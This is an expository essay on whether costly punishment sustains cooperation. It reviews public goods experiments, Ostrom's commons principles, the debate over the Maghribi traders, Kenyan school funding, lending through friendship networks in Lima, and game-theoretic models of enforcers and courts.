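Dreber and colleagues had 104 participants in Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a continuation probability of 0.75. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2 in one version and by 3 in another. Defecting took 1 from the partner. Some participants had a third option, costly punishment, which lowered their own payoff by 1 and their partner's by 4.

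The option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 21 to 52 percent in the first version and from 43 to 60 percent in the second. But average payoffs didn't change significantly in either. In the first version, a cooperative choice added 1 to the pair's total payoff and an act of punishment subtracted 5. People punished in 7.6 percent of choices, which was enough to cancel the gain from the 31-percentage-point rise in cooperation.

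People who punished often earned less, and in one version, the five highest earners never punished at all. The most successful players usually responded to a defection by defecting, as in tit-for-tat. Dreber and colleagues conclude that costly punishment is "maladaptive" in such games and may have evolved for other purposes, such as establishing dominance. However, participants changed partners after each game, so when a punisher taught someone to cooperate, the benefit often went to that person's later partners. The punisher's earnings don't include this benefit, though the unchanged averages suggest that any such benefit was no larger than the damage punishment caused.

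Reputation offers another cheap way to punish. In 2006, Rockenbach and Milinski combined a public goods game with a game in which people could help others after seeing how they had behaved. Refusing to help a free rider saves money, whereas taking tokens from one costs the punisher money. People could choose between groups with different rules, and more of them switched to groups that combined punishment with reputation. According to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases*, costly punishment was two thirds lower in these groups than in those with punishment alone, and the game became highly efficient. People still punished free riders, but less often and more harshly. They seem to have relied on reputation in most cases and saved costly punishment for the worst.

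### One experiment with 360 versions

Punishment thus raised welfare in some experiments and lowered it in others, but the experiments differed in too many ways for a comparison to establish why. Alsobay and colleagues therefore varied 14 features of the public goods game at once, in a study published in *Science* in April 2026. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. The games also differed in features such as the return on contributions, the cost and severity of punishment, and whether members could chat, reward each other or see what others had earned. The researchers ran each version of the game both with and without punishment. The study's 7,100 online participants made 147,618 decisions.

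The study had two waves. The first covered 320 versions, most of them played by a single group, to find out which features mattered. The second tested the resulting predictions on 40 new versions, each played by 8 to 12 groups. The table shows outcomes without and with punishment:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| **Average contribution** | 73% → 80% | 74% → 82% |
| **Average normalised efficiency** | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
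| **Largest loss of efficiency** | 0.78 → 0.44 | 0.72 → 0.40 |
| **Largest gain in efficiency** | 0.56 → 0.80 | 0.63 → 0.81 |

On average, punishment increased contributions but lowered welfare. Contributions rose by 7 percentage points, which would have raised normalised efficiency by 0.07 without punishment or rewards. Efficiency fell by 0.08 instead, so punishment destroyed roughly 15 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. In the second wave, the average loss of efficiency was about half as large (5.5 percent compared with 11 percent) and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

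The measured effect also varied greatly between games. The largest loss was 44 percent in both waves, while the largest gain was 43 percent in the first and 29 percent in the second. The second wave shows the range better, because the first-wave extremes are averages over clusters of similar but not identical games. But Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only a little over a third of the variation reflects real differences between games, and the rest is sampling error. The most extreme results in both waves therefore probably overstate how much punishment can help or harm.

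One reason for the poor average may be that these groups cooperated well without punishment. They contributed 73 percent of their tokens, which left much less room for improvement than in Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment, where groups contributed 26 percent.

### What makes punishment work

Alsobay and colleagues used the first wave to build a statistical model that predicts a group's efficiency with punishment from the rules of the game and the efficiency without punishment. The model accounted for 53 percent of the variation across the new games in the second wave. The average forecast of 53 experts accounted for 2 percent and that of 500 laypeople for 5 percent, and no individual forecaster did better than the model.

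To measure how important each feature was, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled its values at random and checked how much worse the model's predictions became. Shuffling whether members could chat increased the error by 60 percent, more than three times the increase for any other feature. Punishment worked better in groups that could communicate. Members may have used the chat to agree on how much to contribute and whom to punish, but the experiment didn't test this.

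Longer games also made punishment more effective, but only if members could communicate. Groups that talk may be able to establish a norm early and then rarely need to enforce it. Longer games helped less when members could see each other's earnings, perhaps because they noticed that free riders or members who left the punishing to others were earning more.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments in Nottingham and Melbourne, where punishment raised earnings in long games even though players couldn't chat. The difference may be due to the low contributions without punishment in Melbourne, or to the length of the 50-round games, which were longer than any that Alsobay and colleagues studied. Their findings about interactions between features were exploratory, so they are less certain than the average effects.

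The second most important feature was whether people's tokens started out in their private account or in the common project. Starting them in the project made punishment more effective if people could withdraw any amount, but less effective if they had to withdraw all or none. Rewards helped consistently. The severity of a punishment relative to its cost, which many researchers have studied, hardly affected the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the details of the punishment, but acknowledge that their model may have missed a real effect.

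These findings may not apply outside the laboratory. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), co-author Abdullah Almaatouq warns of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings" such as vaccination and recycling. He advises policymakers to run experiments in the setting they care about.

### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

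Some researchers have used punishment experiments to support a theory of human cooperation in which many people are strong reciprocators, who cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who don't, even when they can't expect to benefit. Weak reciprocity, by contrast, relies on the incentives of repeated games, so people cooperate and punish only when they benefit in the long run.

In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that the experiments reveal a real willingness to punish, but argued that they don't show that costly punishment sustains cooperation in real communities. He found no evidence that the small societies studied by anthropologists depend on individuals who make large personal sacrifices to punish others. People in these societies more often gossip about offenders, ridicule them or avoid them. Where communities do impose serious penalties, they typically have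 institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on individual punishers.

Gächter replied that we should expect little punishment where it works, since an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. The experiments support this argument. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's groups with anonymous punishment, average punishment fell from about 0.96 points per person per round in the first half of the game to 0.29 in the second, while contributions rose. Someone who saw only the last few rounds might have concluded that punishment was unimportant.

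This reply shows that costly punishment could matter even if it's rare, but not that it does. A community held together by the fear of losing a good reputation would also have little punishment. To distinguish the two explanations, we need to know what happens after someone breaks a norm. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis studied this in 2012 by having actors break everyday norms in the main underground station in Athens. Some passers-by confronted them, but most did not. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite this experiment as evidence that fear of retaliation is an important reason people don't punish strangers.

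A different reply is that punishers need not lose much if they act together. A free rider can retaliate against one critic more easily than against ten. In a model that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles published in 2010, people first signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others do the same. Each punisher loses less as more people take part, and none wastes effort on punishing alone, so punishers can spread even when they are initially rare.

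In two large experiments, Molleman and colleagues (2019) let participants decide whether to punish someone depending on whether another person did so too. The most common preference was to punish only if the other person also punished. This preference was especially common among people who were reluctant to punish first. Such people may appear unwilling to punish when they are alone with a free rider, but would join in if someone else started. The same preference could leave a group with no punishment at all if everyone waits for someone else to go first.

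## Norms in real communities and where formal enforcement takes over

Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied shared pastures, medieval trade, village schools and lending between neighbours. They can observe who punishes a cheater and what the punisher loses by doing so. They find it harder to tell whether a community is efficient, because they rarely know how well it could have done.

### Neighbours who share land and water

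In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that manage a shared resource themselves. One of them is Törbel, a Swiss village whose families graze their cows on a common alpine pasture. Under a rule from 1517, no family could send more cows up in summer than it could feed in winter. Villagers counted the cows anyway, because each family's share of the cheese depended on how many it sent. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave the official a reason to punish them rather than leave the job to others.

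Ostrom looked for features that long-lasting arrangements had in common and that failed ones often lacked. She proposed eight design principles:

1. The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
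5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller units that manage their own affairs.

Several of these principles fit the theory of repeated games. Monitoring individual users allows a group to punish only the offender, and small first penalties limit the damage when a group punishes someone by mistake. The seventh principle implies that even self-governing communities depend on the state, at least to not interfere with them.

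Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found broad support for Ostrom's design principles, though they suggested splitting three of them into two parts each. But most of this evidence compares communities that succeeded with others that failed, so cause and effect are hard to separate. For example, people who already trust each other may find it easier to agree on monitors and fines.

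Slough and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by combining six field experiments, in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. They randomly chose which communities got help monitoring their forests or water. On average, monitoring modestly reduced how much people took. This is better evidence of causation, but it concerns only one principle, and outsiders introduced the monitoring.

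Ostrom judged arrangements mainly by whether they lasted, and she did not claim that any of them was optimal. Törbel's rule, for example, kept families from buying extra cows for the summer, and the villagers avoided the worst outcome. But the rule tied the size of the herd to the village's hay supply rather than to what the pasture could support, so the result was not necessarily the best one possible.

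In the early 1980s, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and other landowners in Shasta County, California, about cattle that stray onto other people's land. The law made the owner of the cattle pay for the damage in some parts of the county, but usually not in others. Ellickson found that people throughout the county followed the norm that owners are responsible for their animals, and that many didn't know what the law was. Neighbours could have gone to court but rarely did.

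A landowner who found a stray cow usually phoned its owner and put up with minor damage, expecting the neighbour to return the favour some day. If the owner did nothing, the landowner complained to others. Some landowners eventually threatened to injure or kill the animal, and a few did so. They seldom demanded money and almost never sued. Most of these responses were easy for the landowner to carry out, which supports Guala's view that communities rely mainly on sanctions that place little burden on those who impose them.

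Ellickson concluded that close-knit groups develop norms that maximise their members' total welfare in everyday dealings. The Shasta norm is plausibly efficient, since ranchers can often control their cattle more cheaply than their neighbours can fence them out. But he didn't measure what other norms would have cost. His claim also covers only the group's members. He noted that nineteenth-century whalers had effective norms for deciding who owned a harpooned whale, but none that stopped them from killing too many.

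### Did medieval traders punish cheats together?

Unlike a rancher who can see a stray cow, a merchant in Cairo can't see what price an agent gets in Palermo, so the agent could report a lower price and keep the difference. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the western part of the Muslim world, faced this problem in the eleventh century. Historians know about them from letters and other papers kept in the Geniza, a storeroom in a synagogue in Old Cairo.

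The economist Avner Greif has argued since 1989 that the Maghribi traders relied more on reputation within the group than on courts or the threat of losing a single client. An agent who cheated one merchant could expect other Maghribis to stop hiring him.

*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) explains why a merchant would refuse to hire an agent who has cheated only other merchants. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 10. An agent in good standing would lose future business worth 15 if he stole, so he stays honest. A known cheat has no other clients to lose, and his business with this one merchant is worth only 5, so he would steal again. The merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest, and so prefers someone else. Merchants punish the cheat by acting in their own interest. But this works only if they expect each other to avoid him. If they expected others to hire him, he would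 have as much to lose as any other agent, and they could safely hire him too.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reread the five cases that Greif used as direct evidence. In one, Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained in a letter in 1055 that rumours of embezzlement had ruined his name. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily then cut their ties with him. Edwards and Ogilvie found that the letter mentioned no merchants in Sicily and only one correspondent who had stopped replying. Abun was doing business with that man again within four years. They also took a reference to a "court" to mean that Abun had faced legal charges.

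Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather, such as an audience hall. He also cites a later letter in which Abun complained that nobody would become his partner. Abun's reputation suffered among people he hadn't dealt with, but the letters don't show how many of them refused to trade with him.

Another case shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a letter. Khalluf ben Musa sold his own pepper for more than his partner's and shared the gain, although he wanted to end the partnership. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation with other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest he wanted to part from a difficult partner without trouble, and they cite his statement that he expected no gratitude from men.

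They also doubt that news travelled well enough to support group punishment. Letters could take months to cross the Mediterranean, and traders often disputed the rumours in them. Greif answers that a merchant doesn't have to hear about every offence, as long as he can find out about an agent before hiring him, much as a buyer checks a seller's rating online.

Greif reports that only about 2 percent of the Maghribis' agents were Muslims, even though Jews and Muslims often worked together in other kinds of business. In Genoa, by contrast, outsiders handled at least 18 percent of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. Of 745 documents in the main Geniza collection, at most six are court papers about disputes between merchants and agents.

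The small number of court papers doesn't settle whether the courts mattered, because records from Muslim courts may have been less likely to end up in the synagogue. Greif notes that many legal papers on other subjects did survive there, some in Arabic script. But he accepts that a court may see few cases either because it is useless or because it deters cheating effectively. Researchers who look for costly punishment in peaceful communities face the same difficulty.

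The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Greif agrees that the traders used courts for various purposes. Edwards and Ogilvie, in the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements informally. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, argues that the business community did use reputation to enforce agreements, but not in the way Greif proposed. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studies more than 200 of the letters and describes clusters of traders with a few links between them. She argues that such a network could have supported trade with little or no help from public courts.

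A Maghribi trader's reputation therefore probably spread beyond the two people in a deal, though perhaps not to the whole group. We can't tell from this how close their trade came to efficiency, because traders had little reason to write about deals they never made.

### Testing whether sanctions raise cooperation

In *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya*, Miguel and Gugerty (2004) compared many communities in rural western Kenya, where parents and neighbours helped pay for primary schools and villagers maintained shared wells. Schools almost never permanently expelled children whose parents didn't pay, so families could free ride.

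Among 84 schools, those in areas of average ethnic diversity raised less money locally per pupil than those in areas with only one ethnic group, by about 20 percent of average local funding per pupil. Among 667 wells, those in areas of average diversity were 6 percentage points less likely to work, though Miguel and Gugerty consider this result less robust.

Their explanation is that people can put pressure on members of their own ethnic group but not on others. School committee minutes support this. Committees in diverse areas threatened fewer sanctions and put less verbal pressure on parents who hadn't paid. They discussed ordinary administrative matters about as often as other committees, so poor record-keeping doesn't explain the difference. The measures Wolitzky describes included urging parents to pay promptly and asking the village chief to visit them, so even here informal pressure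 relied partly on someone with official authority.

The study provides fairly good evidence that diversity itself lowers funding. Ethnic groups settled these areas in the 1800s and mostly stayed, so the diversity is unlikely to have come from families moving to be near good schools. Diverse areas also resembled the others in income and similar characteristics. The role of sanctions is less certain. Miguel and Gugerty acknowledge that people in diverse areas might care less about schooling, which would reduce both funding and sanctions. Their model also assumes that sanctions work only within ethnic groups, without explaining why.

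*Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (Habyarimana et al., 2007) reports experiments in which 300 residents of a poor neighbourhood in Kampala, Uganda, played games for money. According to Wolitzky, players deciding how much to give someone were as generous to other ethnic groups as to their own when the recipient couldn't see them, but gave more to their own group when the recipient could. A preference for their own group would have appeared in both conditions, so the result suggests that people expected their own group to hold them to a norm.

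The Kenyan pattern isn't universal. In *Collective Action in Diverse Sierra Leone Communities*, Glennerster, Miguel and Rothenberg found no link between local diversity and worse public goods, using 1963 census data to deal with the same problem of people moving. Diverse communities can evidently find other ways to cooperate.

Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2009) studied individual relationships instead of whole communities in two shantytowns in Lima, Peru. Their paper, *Trust and Social Collateral*, treats friendships as security for loans. Suppose Ann wants to borrow from Bob, and their friendship is worth 2 to each of them. Without courts, Bob can safely lend her up to 2, because she would rather repay than lose him as a friend.

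If Ann and Bob both know Carla, she can vouch for Ann. Say Ann's friendship with Carla is worth 3 and Carla's with Bob is worth 4. Ann would pay Carla up to 3 to keep their friendship, and Carla would pass the 3 on to Bob to keep his. Ann can now borrow 2 + 3 = 5. If Carla's friendship with Bob were worth only 1, she would pass on no more than 1, and Ann's limit would be 3. An indirect connection therefore raises the borrowing limit by the value of its weakest friendship.

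Residents named the people they spent the most time with and the friends from whom they had borrowed money in the past year. About 46 percent of households had recently borrowed from people close to them. Adding a connection as strong as the top third of friendships, measured by time spent together, multiplied the probability of borrowing by 2.7. Indirect connections mattered about as much as direct ones, and their effect depended on the weakest link in the chain, as the model predicts. Karlan and colleagues argue that kindness or the spread of information wouldn't produce this pattern.

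But nobody assigned friendships at random. People may spend more time together because one has lent the other money, or because they live next door and have the same needs. The model also assumes that breaking a promise ends a friendship, but the survey didn't record what happened after a default. The pattern is some evidence that friendships secure loans, but it can't show how many worthwhile loans never took place.

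### When punishing is someone's job

In all these communities, people punish mainly by withdrawing help, trade or friendship. Modern societies leave serious offences to police and courts, whose officials also need a reason to do their job. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) models enforcers who lose something when they punish. They still punish because they benefit from other people's cooperation, and everyone will stop cooperating if an offence goes unpunished.

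In one example, eleven people each choose an effort x, which lowers their own payoff by x and raises each other person's by √x. The efficient effort is 25. If δ = 0.2 and the only threat is that everyone stops contributing, the highest effort they can sustain is 4. At that level, someone who shirks saves 4 today and loses 16 in every later period, a loss with a present value of 4.

Suppose that one of the eleven stops producing and becomes an enforcer, who can spend 1 to take 2 from an offender. The other ten can then sustain the efficient effort of 25. The enforcer gets 50 per period from them, and continuing to receive it is worth 12.5 today. The enforcer is therefore willing to spend 12.5 on punishing a shirker, which takes 25 from the shirker and cancels what he saved by shirking. The group's total payoff rises from 176 to 250 per period, even though it has one fewer producer.

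It may seem that the group should also withdraw cooperation from offenders. Suppose that after an offence, only the offender works for one period while the other producers do nothing. The table shows the highest effort that the ten producers can then sustain:

| What 1 unit of punishment takes from the offender | Enforcer alone | Enforcer plus one period without others' effort |
|---|---|---|
| **2 units** | 25 | 10.2 |
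| **0.5 units** | 1.6 | 4.6 |

When punishment is effective, adding the community's response does harm. Enforcers punish only because they expect cooperation to continue, so interrupting cooperation reduces how much punishment they are willing to carry out. When punishment is weak, the community's response does more good than the punishment it replaces. The group would then do better without an enforcer, since an effort of 4.6 from ten people yields a total of only about 169.

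Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that if each unit of punishment always takes at least one unit from the offender, the best equilibrium uses only the enforcer, who punishes each offence once. Spreading the penalty over several periods would weaken it, because an offender still being punished for one offence would have less reason to start working again. If a community can exclude only the offender from the benefits of cooperation, weak enforcers and ostracism work well together.

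Enforcers also make mistakes less dangerous. Under contagion, one person's mistake can set off a collapse, but with enforcers, a collapse happens only if a producer shirks by mistake and an enforcer then fails to punish. If each happens 1 percent of the time, both happen once in 10,000 opportunities.

But the threat that motivates the enforcer isn't renegotiation-proof, because everyone would rather overlook a lapse than give up cooperation forever. The basic model also leaves out enforcers who use their power to rob citizens. Acemoglu and Wolitzky regard this as a similar problem, since citizens could also respond to abuse by withdrawing cooperation. In both cases, the community has to notice what its enforcers do.

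### Public rulings without police

A court can also help a community that has no police. In *What Is Law?* (2012), Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast model buyers who can punish a dishonest seller only through a boycott but disagree about what counts as cheating.

Suppose a seller with two buyers gains 6 by delivering poor goods and loses 4 for each buyer who boycotts. Deterring the seller then takes both buyers. Boycotting costs a buyer 1, and if both do it, each gains 3 from better treatment later. A buyer should therefore boycott only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will too. A late delivery might seem outrageous to one buyer and normal to the other. If neither knows what the other thinks, both may do nothing even when both feel cheated.

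A public ruling that the seller was at fault gives both buyers the same signal. Like Gintis's traffic light, it changes what they expect of each other without forcing anyone to do anything. But buyers can ignore a ruling, and they will if they expect others to.

Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why legal systems have features such as public, clear and stable rules. Buyers can't coordinate on a ruling if they haven't heard of it or interpret it differently. Each buyer must also agree with the rulings often enough to want the system to survive. By joining a boycott, buyers show each other that they still support the system. A court that always favoured one buyer would lose the other's support and could no longer deter sellers.

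This model separates deciding what counts as an offence from punishing it, two jobs we usually associate with the state. A community may need an official to decide what counts as an offence even if its members can do the punishing themselves.

### Communities and markets

Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing model people who deal both with their own community and with strangers in a market. They find that communities and formal enforcement can support each other. For example, suppose a trader can gain 5 by cheating a stranger. Neither a fine of 3 nor the loss of community goodwill worth 3 would be enough to deter this alone. But if a conviction leads to both, the trader faces a loss of 6 and stays honest. The conviction informs the community of the cheating, and the community then withdraws its goodwill, a penalty the court can't impose.

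Markets can also weaken communities, because someone who can easily buy from strangers has less to lose when neighbours refuse to help. In 1996, Rachel Kranton showed that trade between regular partners can weaken markets too. If most people trade only with partners they know, few are left in the open market, so finding a buyer or seller there takes longer. This gives people a reason to keep to their partners, even when everyone would be better off in a larger market.

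### The price of a closed community

Community enforcement often works best among people who share many friends, but these people know fewer others. Suppose every friendship is worth 2. If Ann's two friends also know each other, she can borrow up to 4 from either, because each can vouch for her to the other. If they don't know each other but each has one other friend, Ann can borrow only 2 from any one person, but she can ask four people instead of two. Ann therefore needs the closed group to borrow 3, but the open network gives her more people to ask for useful advice. Karlan and colleagues expect tight networks where people exchange valuable things, as diamond dealers in New York do, and loose ones where they mostly exchange small favours.

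The Maghribis gave up some trade to stay within their group. Greif reports that they considered trade with the Christian world the most profitable, yet they didn't employ Italian Jewish traders as agents. An outsider couldn't expect other Maghribis to hire him later, so he had less reason to be honest with a Maghribi who hired him. In Greif's account, the Genoese relied more on courts and on lasting ties between individual merchants and agents, which made it easier to work with outsiders. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise his argument, public institutions proved more efficient once trade expanded in the late Middle Ages.

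Outsiders bear part of the loss. In 1483 the villagers of Törbel decided that a stranger who bought land in the village would gain no right to use the common pasture. This kept the herd small and the users well known to each other, in line with Ostrom's first principle, but it shut newcomers out.

Members don't necessarily benefit equally either. In Törbel, a family with enough hay for ten cows could use twice as much of the common pasture as a family with enough for five. In 2001, the economist Bina Agarwal described community forestry groups in India and Nepal in which women had little say. Some of these groups banned firewood collection and their forests recovered, but women then had to walk much farther to find firewood.

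Informal punishment can also be unfair to the accused. Abun could not make distant merchants hear his side, and some of the rumours he complained about grew with each retelling. A court can at least require evidence, but it may also favour its own members. In the Muslim courts of the time, for example, Jews generally could not serve as trusted witnesses.

A closed community can admit new members, but often only as fast as people get to know them. Maghribi traders in Egypt married into local Jewish merchant families, which let them shift more of their business to the Syrian coast, where their in-laws already traded.
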